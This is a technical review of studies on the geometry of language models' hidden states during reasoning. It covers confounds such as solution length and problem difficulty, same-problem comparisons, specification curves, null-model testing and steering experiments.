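On programming problems, the Rasch model estimates the ability of the reasoning model QwQ-32B at 0.82 and that of its baseline, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, at −1.89. The predicted success rates are 69 and 13 per cent for a problem of difficulty 0, and 24 and 2 per cent for a problem of difficulty 2. QwQ's predicted odds of success are about 15 times the baseline's on every problem, because the Rasch model assumes that the relative difficulty of the problems is the same for all language models.

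The scale agrees moderately with outside measures. Its rank correlation is 0.55 with Codeforces ratings, 0.42 with MATH levels and 0.56 with the number of clauses in satisfiability problems. Some disagreement is expected because MATH has only five levels and Codeforces ratings depend on who enters the contests. Removing any one of the 32 models used to define the scale hardly changes the order of the problems, with rank correlations above 0.99. But those 32 include all 11 models whose geometry Gjølbye and colleagues study, so a problem's difficulty partly reflects whether those same models solved it. Refitting the scale with only the other 21 models would remove this overlap.

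Success rates also depend on how the answers are scored. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest estimated ability of all 32 models in programming and satisfiability, but its estimate in mathematics is only 1.02, compared with 3.13 for the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It seems more likely that the scoring missed many of its answers, or that they were incomplete, than that it is so much worse at mathematics. One such model has little effect on a scale fitted to 32 models, but a formatting issue common to many of them would make some problems look harder than they are.

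Satisfiability problems also have only two possible answers, so a guess is right about half the time, and the Rasch model has no term for guessing. Suppose that weak models answer "satisfiable" 80 per cent of the time whatever the problem. They will get 80 per cent of the satisfiable problems right and 20 per cent of the unsatisfiable ones. The Rasch model will then place the two kinds about 2.8 units apart on the difficulty scale, which is as large as the gap in programming ability between QwQ and its baseline.

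The scoring rule might create this kind of bias. Gjølbye and colleagues take the first "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" in the text as the answer, ignoring capitals. If the search includes the chain of thought, a model that begins by restating the question ("is this satisfiable?") is scored as answering "satisfiable". The difficulty scale could then partly reflect whether a problem is satisfiable, and so could any correlation between difficulty and geometry. Calculating the correlation separately for satisfiable and unsatisfiable problems would show whether this happens.

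Solution length is a poor substitute for these scales. Chen and colleagues (2025), cited by Gjølbye and colleagues, found that reasoning models can generate thousands of unnecessary tokens on easy problems. Length also varies between attempts at the same problem, even though its difficulty stays the same. And a researcher who measures difficulty by length cannot correct for length without also removing difficulty.

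### Do harder problems need more dimensions?

According to *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, solutions to harder problems spread over more directions. The researchers chose 43 problems from the lowest MATH level and 43 from the highest, and ran three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on each problem three times. They calculated $d_{95}$ along each solution at a layer three quarters of the way through the model. "Difficulty AUC" in the table measures how well this kind of dimension alone distinguishes the two levels.

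| Model | $d_{95}$, easy | $d_{95}$, hard | Ratio | Difficulty AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 133 | 186 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 1.5B | 127 | 206 | 1.6 | 0.94 |
| 7B | 155 | 285 | 1.8 | 0.96 |

These are large differences, but $d_{95}$ tends to rise with the number of states. To produce the gap, the 7B model's hard solutions would need to be only 1.8 times as long as its easy ones if $d_{95}$ grew in proportion to length, or about 3.3 times as long if it grew with the square root of length. Either ratio is plausible for the easiest and hardest levels of MATH, with a limit of 1,200 tokens.

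The AUC is also high in the first 20 per cent of each solution (0.91, 0.93 and 0.95), but using a fixed fraction does not remove the effect of length. The paper's 64-token test concerns correctness. An equivalent test for difficulty would calculate $d_{95}$ from the same number of tokens in every solution and compare its AUC with that of token count alone. Caution is warranted because Gjølbye and colleagues found that most of the link between difficulty and their similar measure, PCA90, disappeared after they corrected for length.

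Hard MATH problems may also have longer statements and use different notation, which the solutions repeat. A researcher could reduce these differences by writing problems from one template, such as a chain of additions in which only the number of steps varies. By reading the same number of tokens from each solution, the researcher could then compare easy and hard problems with nearly the same vocabulary.

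### When correct solutions come from easy problems

*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* also predicts which solutions are correct. The 0.5B model succeeds on 64 per cent of its attempts at easy problems but only 12 per cent at hard ones, so a predictor could do well by detecting only the difficulty level. The second column below gives the AUC, calculated from the paper's success rates, of a rule that labels every easy attempt correct and every hard attempt wrong.

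| Model | Difficulty level alone | Geometry, first 20% | Geometry, whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1.5B | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 7B | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

For the 1.5B model, difficulty level alone predicts correctness better than the early geometry and about as well as the full geometry. For the other two models, the geometry may carry more information beyond the level, but problems within a level also vary in difficulty. The features include the state at the first generated token, which can reflect how hard the question looks before any reasoning appears. Predicting correctness among hard problems only would be a useful check. The 7B model is well suited to this because it succeeded in 62 of its 129 attempts at them.

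The same confound affects any comparison between clouds of correct and incorrect solutions, including REMA's, even when the labels are reliable. The correct cloud contains more solutions to easy problems, which may come from different branches of mathematics than hard ones. An incorrect solution could then lie far from the correct cloud because of its subject.

Gjølbye and colleagues test whether difficulty still predicts geometry when they analyze correct and incorrect solutions separately. On programming problems, the reasoning models show a positive length-corrected correlation between difficulty and directness in both groups, though it is smaller among incorrect solutions. For the baselines, the correlation is near zero in both groups. The difference between the reasoning models and the baselines therefore doesn't come only from their different success rates.

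However, selecting correct solutions introduces its own bias. If a model solves an easy problem nine times in ten and a hard one only once in ten, the correct group includes most of its attempts at the easy problem but only its rare successes on the hard one, which may be more direct than its typical work on hard problems. Gjølbye and colleagues also point out that difficulty and correctness remain related within each group, so this check only complements the main analysis.

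### Right and wrong without reasoning

Correctness would not be a measure of reasoning even if difficulty were perfectly controlled. Zhou and colleagues cite Marks and Tegmark (2024), who found linear structure in models' hidden states for true and false statements. Judging a short factual statement, such as one about a country's capital, may require only recall. A model could therefore use the same direction to represent "true" or "probably right" for both facts and mathematical results. A probe that separates correct from incorrect solutions might be detecting that direction.

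To test whether the geometry is specific to reasoning, a researcher could train a probe on true and false factual statements and apply it to solved math problems. If the probe separated correct from incorrect solutions as well as one trained on solutions did, the geometry would be better described as truth or confidence than as reasoning. If it failed, the model would at least encode the two kinds of correctness differently, though wording or length could still explain the difference.

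Correct answers also don't guarantee correct reasoning. If a model works out 20 per cent of a set of yes-or-no problems and guesses the rest, it will get 60 per cent right, and two thirds of those correct answers will be guesses. Comparing its right and wrong answers would mostly mean comparing lucky guesses with unlucky ones, and could miss a difference between reasoning and guessing.

### Several attempts at the same problem

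A cleaner way to study correctness is to let a model attempt the same problem many times and compare its successes with its failures. Suppose that a geometric statistic for attempt $r$ at problem $i$ is

$$g_{ir}=a_i+\delta c_{ir}+e_{ir},$$

where $a_i$ includes everything fixed about the problem, $c_{ir}$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for an incorrect one, and $e_{ir}$ is noise. The difference between the average correct and the average incorrect attempt at problem $i$ is then $\delta$ plus noise. Subject, difficulty and the wording of the question all cancel, without the researcher having to measure any of them.

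The following invented example shows how much the result can change. Directness is 0.10 in every attempt at an easy problem and 0.04 in every attempt at a hard one:

| | Correct attempts | Incorrect attempts | Directness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 9 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Hard problem | 1 | 9 | 0.04 |

If the researcher pools attempts across problems, average directness is 0.094 for correct attempts and 0.046 for incorrect ones, so correct reasoning seems about twice as direct. But within each problem, there is no difference between them. The researcher can also calculate AUC within problems by comparing each correct attempt only with incorrect attempts at the same problem.

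The method needs problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. With a success rate of $p$ and $n$ independent attempts, the chance of seeing both outcomes is $1-p^n-(1-p)^n$:

| Success rate | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 27% | 41% | 96% |
| 99% | 3% | 5% | 26% |

*Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* therefore has too few attempts per problem for this comparison, with only three. Gjølbye and colleagues have five, and in some analyses 30 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which are the most promising existing data for comparing attempts at the same problem. The result would mainly describe problems of medium difficulty, since very easy and very hard ones would still drop out.

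Attempts at the same problem can still differ in length and wording. For example, incorrect attempts may be more likely to reach the token limit or contain words of doubt. Reading the same number of tokens from each attempt and stopping before the answer removes the simplest of these differences.

A researcher can go further by starting all attempts from the same partial solution. The model would write the first half of a solution once and then complete it 30 times. The text and hidden states would be identical up to that point, so any difference between successes and failures would arise afterwards. The researcher could then move the starting point later, one step at a time, to see where the success rate changes and whether the geometry changes at the same step.

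## How can a study show that its result does not depend on these choices?

Every study of this kind must choose tokens, a pooling rule, layers, an estimator, a length correction and a control, and there are usually several reasonable options for each. Short et al. (2026) observe that such choices in research generally are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis. If a study reports only one combination, readers can't tell whether another would have given the same result.

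### Running all the defensible analyses

Researchers can run every reasonable combination of choices and publish all the results, which psychologists call a *multiverse analysis*. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) describes a similar method. The researcher first lists every combination of choices, or *specification*, that fits the theory, is statistically valid and does not duplicate another. They then run them all and plot the estimates in order of size, with the choices behind each one marked below. Finally, they test the whole set of estimates against those from shuffled data.

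They tried it on a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Five decisions, such as which storms to exclude, gave 1,728 specifications. Most estimates had the predicted sign, but only 37 specifications (2.1 per cent) supported the claim with a statistically significant result. If names had no effect, about 2.5 per cent of valid tests would reach significance in the predicted direction.

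The expected share is 2.5 per cent however much the specifications overlap, but the overlap affects how much the actual share can differ from it. If all 1,728 were near copies of one analysis, nearly all or nearly none would be significant. To account for this overlap, the third step is to shuffle the names among the hurricanes many times and rerun every specification on each shuffled dataset. This removes any link between names and deaths but leaves the specifications as dependent on each other as before.

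Gjølbye and colleagues vary their length correction, layer and answer boundary, but mostly one at a time, which can miss effects that appear only when these choices change together. Testing every combination of their four corrections, five layers and two boundary rules would give 40 estimates for each model and domain, and their public archive contains the data needed to do this.

### A worked example with 180 estimates

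Suppose a researcher claims that hidden states have a lower dimension during reasoning than during other tasks. The researcher pools each of 200 solutions into one point, does the same for a control, and subtracts the control's TwoNN dimension from that of the solutions. The options are:

- four token segments: the whole solution segment, its first 200 tokens, its last 200 tokens, or the last token of each sentence
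- three pooling rules: mean, maximum or last token
- five evenly spaced layers
- three controls: long answers to factual questions, summaries of equal length, or copies of the same solutions

This makes 4 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 180 estimates, but some are duplicates. The whole segment, its last 200 tokens and its sentence ends all finish on the same token, so last-token pooling gives the same vector for all three. Removing the 30 duplicates leaves 150 estimates, 50 for each control. Here are some invented results:

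| Control | Lowest | Median | Highest | Shuffles with a median at least as low, out of 999 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | −7.0 | −4.0 | −1.1 | 2 | 0.003 |
| Summaries | −3.8 | −1.2 | +1.5 | 120 | 0.121 |
| Copies | −2.6 | +0.1 | +2.4 | 540 | 0.541 |

If the researcher reported only the strongest result, readers would conclude that reasoning uses seven fewer dimensions. That figure is the most extreme of 150 results, and it comes from the control that differs most from the solutions in wording and subject. When the solutions are compared with the copies, which contain exactly the same text, the typical difference is about zero, so the low dimension in this example seems to come from the text.

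For the last two columns, the researcher shuffles the "reasoning" and "control" labels, recalculates all 50 estimates with the same shuffled labels, and records the median estimate. Each summary or copy corresponds to a particular solution, so the researcher should swap labels only within these pairs.

Averaging the three medians would give −1.7, which has no useful interpretation. The comparison with factual answers tests whether two kinds of text differ, while the comparison with copies tests whether producing a solution differs from repeating it. Combining two specifications makes sense only if a disagreement between them would count against the claim. For example, the first and last 200 tokens belong in one set for a claim about reasoning throughout a solution, but not for a claim about how reasoning begins.

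The 150 estimates are also not independent, because they share problems, texts and often tokens. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the average of all 150 would be about as precise as the average of two independent estimates. Even with that correlation and no true effect anywhere, the chance that at least one estimate passed a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level would be about 62 per cent, so a researcher would often be able to select a favourable result.

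### One study from claim to replication

A specification curve can't rescue a design that leaves out the right control. Suppose a researcher thinks that a reasoning model's path is more direct on hard programming problems than on easy ones, for reasons beyond the words it writes. A complete study could go as follows:

1. State the claim and what would count against it. Here, the correlation between difficulty and directness should be higher when the model solves problems than when it copies the same solutions from the prompt.
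2. Fix the segment and layers in advance, for example the first 1,000 tokens of the solution segment at the middle layer. List the alternatives for the specification curve at the same time. Simonsohn and colleagues recommend registering the whole set before the analysis.
3. Set aside 100 of the 500 problems, with all their attempts, for choosing any remaining settings, and leave the other 400 untouched until the settings are final.
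4. Deal with length. The fixed prefix does this, but the study should report how many solutions were too short at each level of difficulty.
5. Run the controls: directness calculated from the embeddings alone, and directness while the model copies each solution.
6. Resample problems to get an error bar for the difference between the two correlations. Then run every listed alternative, both on the real data and after swapping the "solving" and "copying" labels within randomly chosen problems.
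7. Repeat the study in a second model family without changing the settings to suit the result.

### Why the sample size is the number of problems

Tokens from one solution share a subject, a style and much of their context, so they are not independent observations. Suppose that a study has $n$ problems with $T$ tokens each, that the measured quantity has standard deviation $\sigma$, and that two tokens from the same problem have a correlation of $\rho$. The standard error of the average is then

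$$\text{SE}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{nT}}\sqrt{1+(T-1)\rho}.$$

With 200 problems, 500 tokens each and $\sigma=1$, a researcher who treats all 100,000 tokens as independent gets a standard error of 0.003. If $\rho$ is only 0.1, the correct standard error is 0.023, about seven times as large. An average of 0.02 would appear more than six standard errors from zero when it is less than one. The researcher would need more problems to reduce the standard error much further, because reading more tokens per problem can't bring it below $\sigma\sqrt{\rho/n}$, which is 0.022 here.

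Resampling by problem accounts for this. The researcher draws 200 problems at random with replacement, keeps all tokens and attempts from each one, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the results gives the error bar. Gjølbye and colleagues calculate the intervals in their steering experiment this way.

This procedure needs a change for nearest-neighbour dimensions. When problems are drawn with replacement, about 63 per cent of the points in a sample have an exact copy, so their nearest neighbour is at distance zero and TwoNN fails. Drawing half of the problems without replacement avoids the copies. For statistics that behave like averages, the standard deviation across many such half-samples roughly equals the standard error for the full set.

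Repeated attempts at the same problem are not independent. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on programming problems, Gjølbye and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.80 for directness, which is roughly the correlation between two attempts at the same problem. At that level, 500 problems with 30 attempts each estimate average directness about as precisely as 620 independent attempts would. With five attempts per problem, the equivalent is about 595. They conclude that five attempts give reasonably stable estimates.

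That conclusion holds for raw directness but less well for their main result. After length correction, the correlation between difficulty and directness is +0.51 with all 30 attempts but averages +0.44 with five (interval +0.37 to +0.49). This is probably because the correction removes much of the stable difference between problems but leaves most of the noise. If it removed nine tenths of the stable variance and none of the noise, five attempts would give about +0.43. Published correlations from five attempts may therefore be somewhat too small.

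### What carries over to a second model family?

A result in one model family could come from its tokeniser, its architecture or its training data. Repeating the study in another family tests this, but the two sets of measurements are not on the same scale.

| Difference | Example | What it affects | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser | Qwen2.5 splits "12345" into five tokens, Llama 3 into two | Path length, and the weight of numbers in an average | Read at sentence ends |
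| Depth | 32 layers in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 40 in Phi-4-Reasoning | Which layers correspond | Match layers on neutral texts |
| Width | 4,096 and 5,120 numbers per state in the same two models | Raw distances, and how easily a probe fits | Compare each model with its own control |
| Delimiters | Different formats for opening the reasoning | Where the segment starts and ends | Test several boundary rules |
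| Activation scale | Longer states in one model than in another | Raw distances and curvature | Use ratios or ranks |

For these reasons, Gjølbye and colleagues compare probe scores only within matched pairs, and their own results support this caution. In programming, a probe for difficulty scores higher on Phi-4-Reasoning than on any other reasoning model, explaining 37 per cent of the variance. On satisfiability problems, the same model has the lowest score of all 11, at 16 per cent. Neither score measures how much information the Phi family encodes about difficulty in general.

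The safest statistics to compare across models are those that rank problems within each model, such as the correlation between difficulty and directness, or that measure the distance from a control in the same model. An AUC is also comparable if both models are tested on the same problems and the same control. Directness and TwoNN don't depend on activation scale, but the tokeniser can affect them, so comparing their change from control to reasoning is better than comparing their raw values.

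A direction in one model's state space does not necessarily have a counterpart in another's. Gjølbye and colleagues tried to transfer six directions, each associated with a behaviour such as verification, from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the second model, four of the six had absolute correlations below 0.04 with the behaviour they were supposed to track. The best direction reached 0.16, but it also correlated with difficulty. The failure could come from a real difference between the models or from the mapping between their spaces, which matched states by nearest neighbour.

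Counting models can also overstate how well a result replicates. All six reasoning models in the study have a positive corrected correlation on programming problems. If the models were independent, this would happen by chance one time in 64. But four were distilled from the same model, DeepSeek-R1, and if those four count as one, the chance is one in eight. The matched baselines, which stay near zero, are better evidence than this count.

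The shared teacher matters for at least one result. Gjølbye and colleagues calculated what share of the link between difficulty and directness goes along with changes of strategy in the text. This share was 71 to 145 per cent in the four R1-distilled models (values above 100 are possible when two effects have opposite signs), but only 28 per cent in QwQ-32B and 30 per cent in Phi-4-Reasoning. In Phi, verification had the strongest association instead. A study of the distilled models alone would have found the same pattern in all four and missed this difference.

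### Null models and the dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, since many methods find plausible explanations even in networks with random weights.

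The paper proposes testing each result against an explicit *null model*, a version of the network that lacks the mechanism under study. The researcher applies the same method to $B$ null versions and calculates

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of null results at least as strong as the real one}}{B+1}.$$

Twenty null versions are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21. Pandey and colleagues used one fixed random seed for each of their shuffled-label, untrained-network and shuffled-layer controls. With a single null result, the p-value can't be lower than 0.5, however large the difference is.

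In one experiment, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT, an early language model, better than guessing at every layer. But no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of 100 versions of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random versions. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance, and probes still explained about 38 per cent after the states had passed through random layers. Trained layers eventually did better than that, but comparing them only with guessing would have counted information already in the embeddings as something the layers had added.

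Some of the proposed null models don't suit geometry. Randomly rotating the hidden states takes almost no compute, but it leaves all distances and angles unchanged, so TwoNN, PCA90, directness and curvature would be the same in every null version and the p-value would always be 1. An untrained network is more useful. It can't write a solution, so the researcher has to run it over text from the trained model, and the test then measures how much of the geometry comes from the text and the architecture.

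*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also answers the objection that the field needs better methods, not more statistics. It argues that many better methods, such as probes with limited capacity, are already statistical remedies. This is partly right, but some improvements do more than any statistical test could. For example, reading the same number of tokens from every solution removes a confound that would remain in a comparison with random weights, however small the p-value.

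Several incompatible explanations often fit the same evidence equally well, and preferring the simplest does not always help, because several may be equally simple. Even if a network implements one particular algorithm, as a realist might argue, researchers can identify it only with evidence that rules out the alternatives. Similarly, point clouds of very different shapes can have a low TwoNN value, and showing that the value does not come from a random network leaves open which shape produced it.

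Others would judge an explanation by its practical usefulness. The paper accepts this aim but notes that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false positives if it has no null model. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. That seems reasonable as long as researchers label such work as exploratory and test the hypotheses on new problems.

### What do interventions add?

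All of the tests so far measure associations. Even if difficulty and directness are reliably linked in several families, neither necessarily influences the other. In an intervention, researchers change something inside the model and measure what follows.

Gjølbye and colleagues, working mainly with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, tested whether the direction a linear probe uses to predict difficulty also produces the link between difficulty and directness. When they removed this direction from the recorded states, the length-corrected correlation changed by no more than 0.02 per cent at any of five layers, in either programming or mathematics. They then removed further directions until a linear probe could barely predict difficulty, which took three rounds in programming and six in mathematics. The correlation in programming went from 0.4829 to 0.4828.

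These two results were almost inevitable. The states have 3,584 dimensions, and if all carried equal variance, removing one would shorten a typical distance by about 0.014 per cent. The correlation could have changed noticeably only if the difficulty direction accounted for a large share of the model's movement. The researchers also edited the states after the model had finished running, so the edits could not affect its behaviour.

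The steering experiment is a better test of cause. While the model was generating its chain of thought, the researchers added the difficulty direction to its states at one layer, using nine strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations. For comparison, they did the same with a random direction and with one perpendicular to the difficulty direction. Adding the same vector to every state doesn't change the distances between states at that layer, so any effect on directness there would have to come through the model's later computation or the text it wrote.

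Gjølbye and colleagues found no consistent effect. The corrected correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 with the difficulty direction, 0.26 to 0.43 with the random one and 0.32 to 0.49 with the perpendicular one, and it did not rise or fall steadily with strength for any of the three. The length of the reasoning stayed within about 5 per cent. They conclude that the model's encoding of difficulty and the geometry of its path appear to be independent consequences of reasoning training.

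The data support a weaker conclusion. A straight line fitted to the nine values for the difficulty direction falls by about 0.03 from one end to the other, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.18 to +0.13. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible. The three runs with no steering at all already differ by 0.20. (The reported average lengths, 38,000 to 41,000 tokens, also exceed the 32,768-token limit stated for the main experiments, so the settings or the way of counting must have been different.)

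It is also unclear whether the steering changed the model's estimate of how hard the problems were. The researchers set the steering strength from states averaged over several attempts, which vary less than individual states, so the added vector may have been small compared with ordinary movement from token to token. A null result would be more informative if the same intervention had changed something else related to difficulty, such as the model's estimate of its chance of success. If that estimate moved steadily with steering strength while directness stayed the same, that would be good evidence that this representation of difficulty does not control the path.
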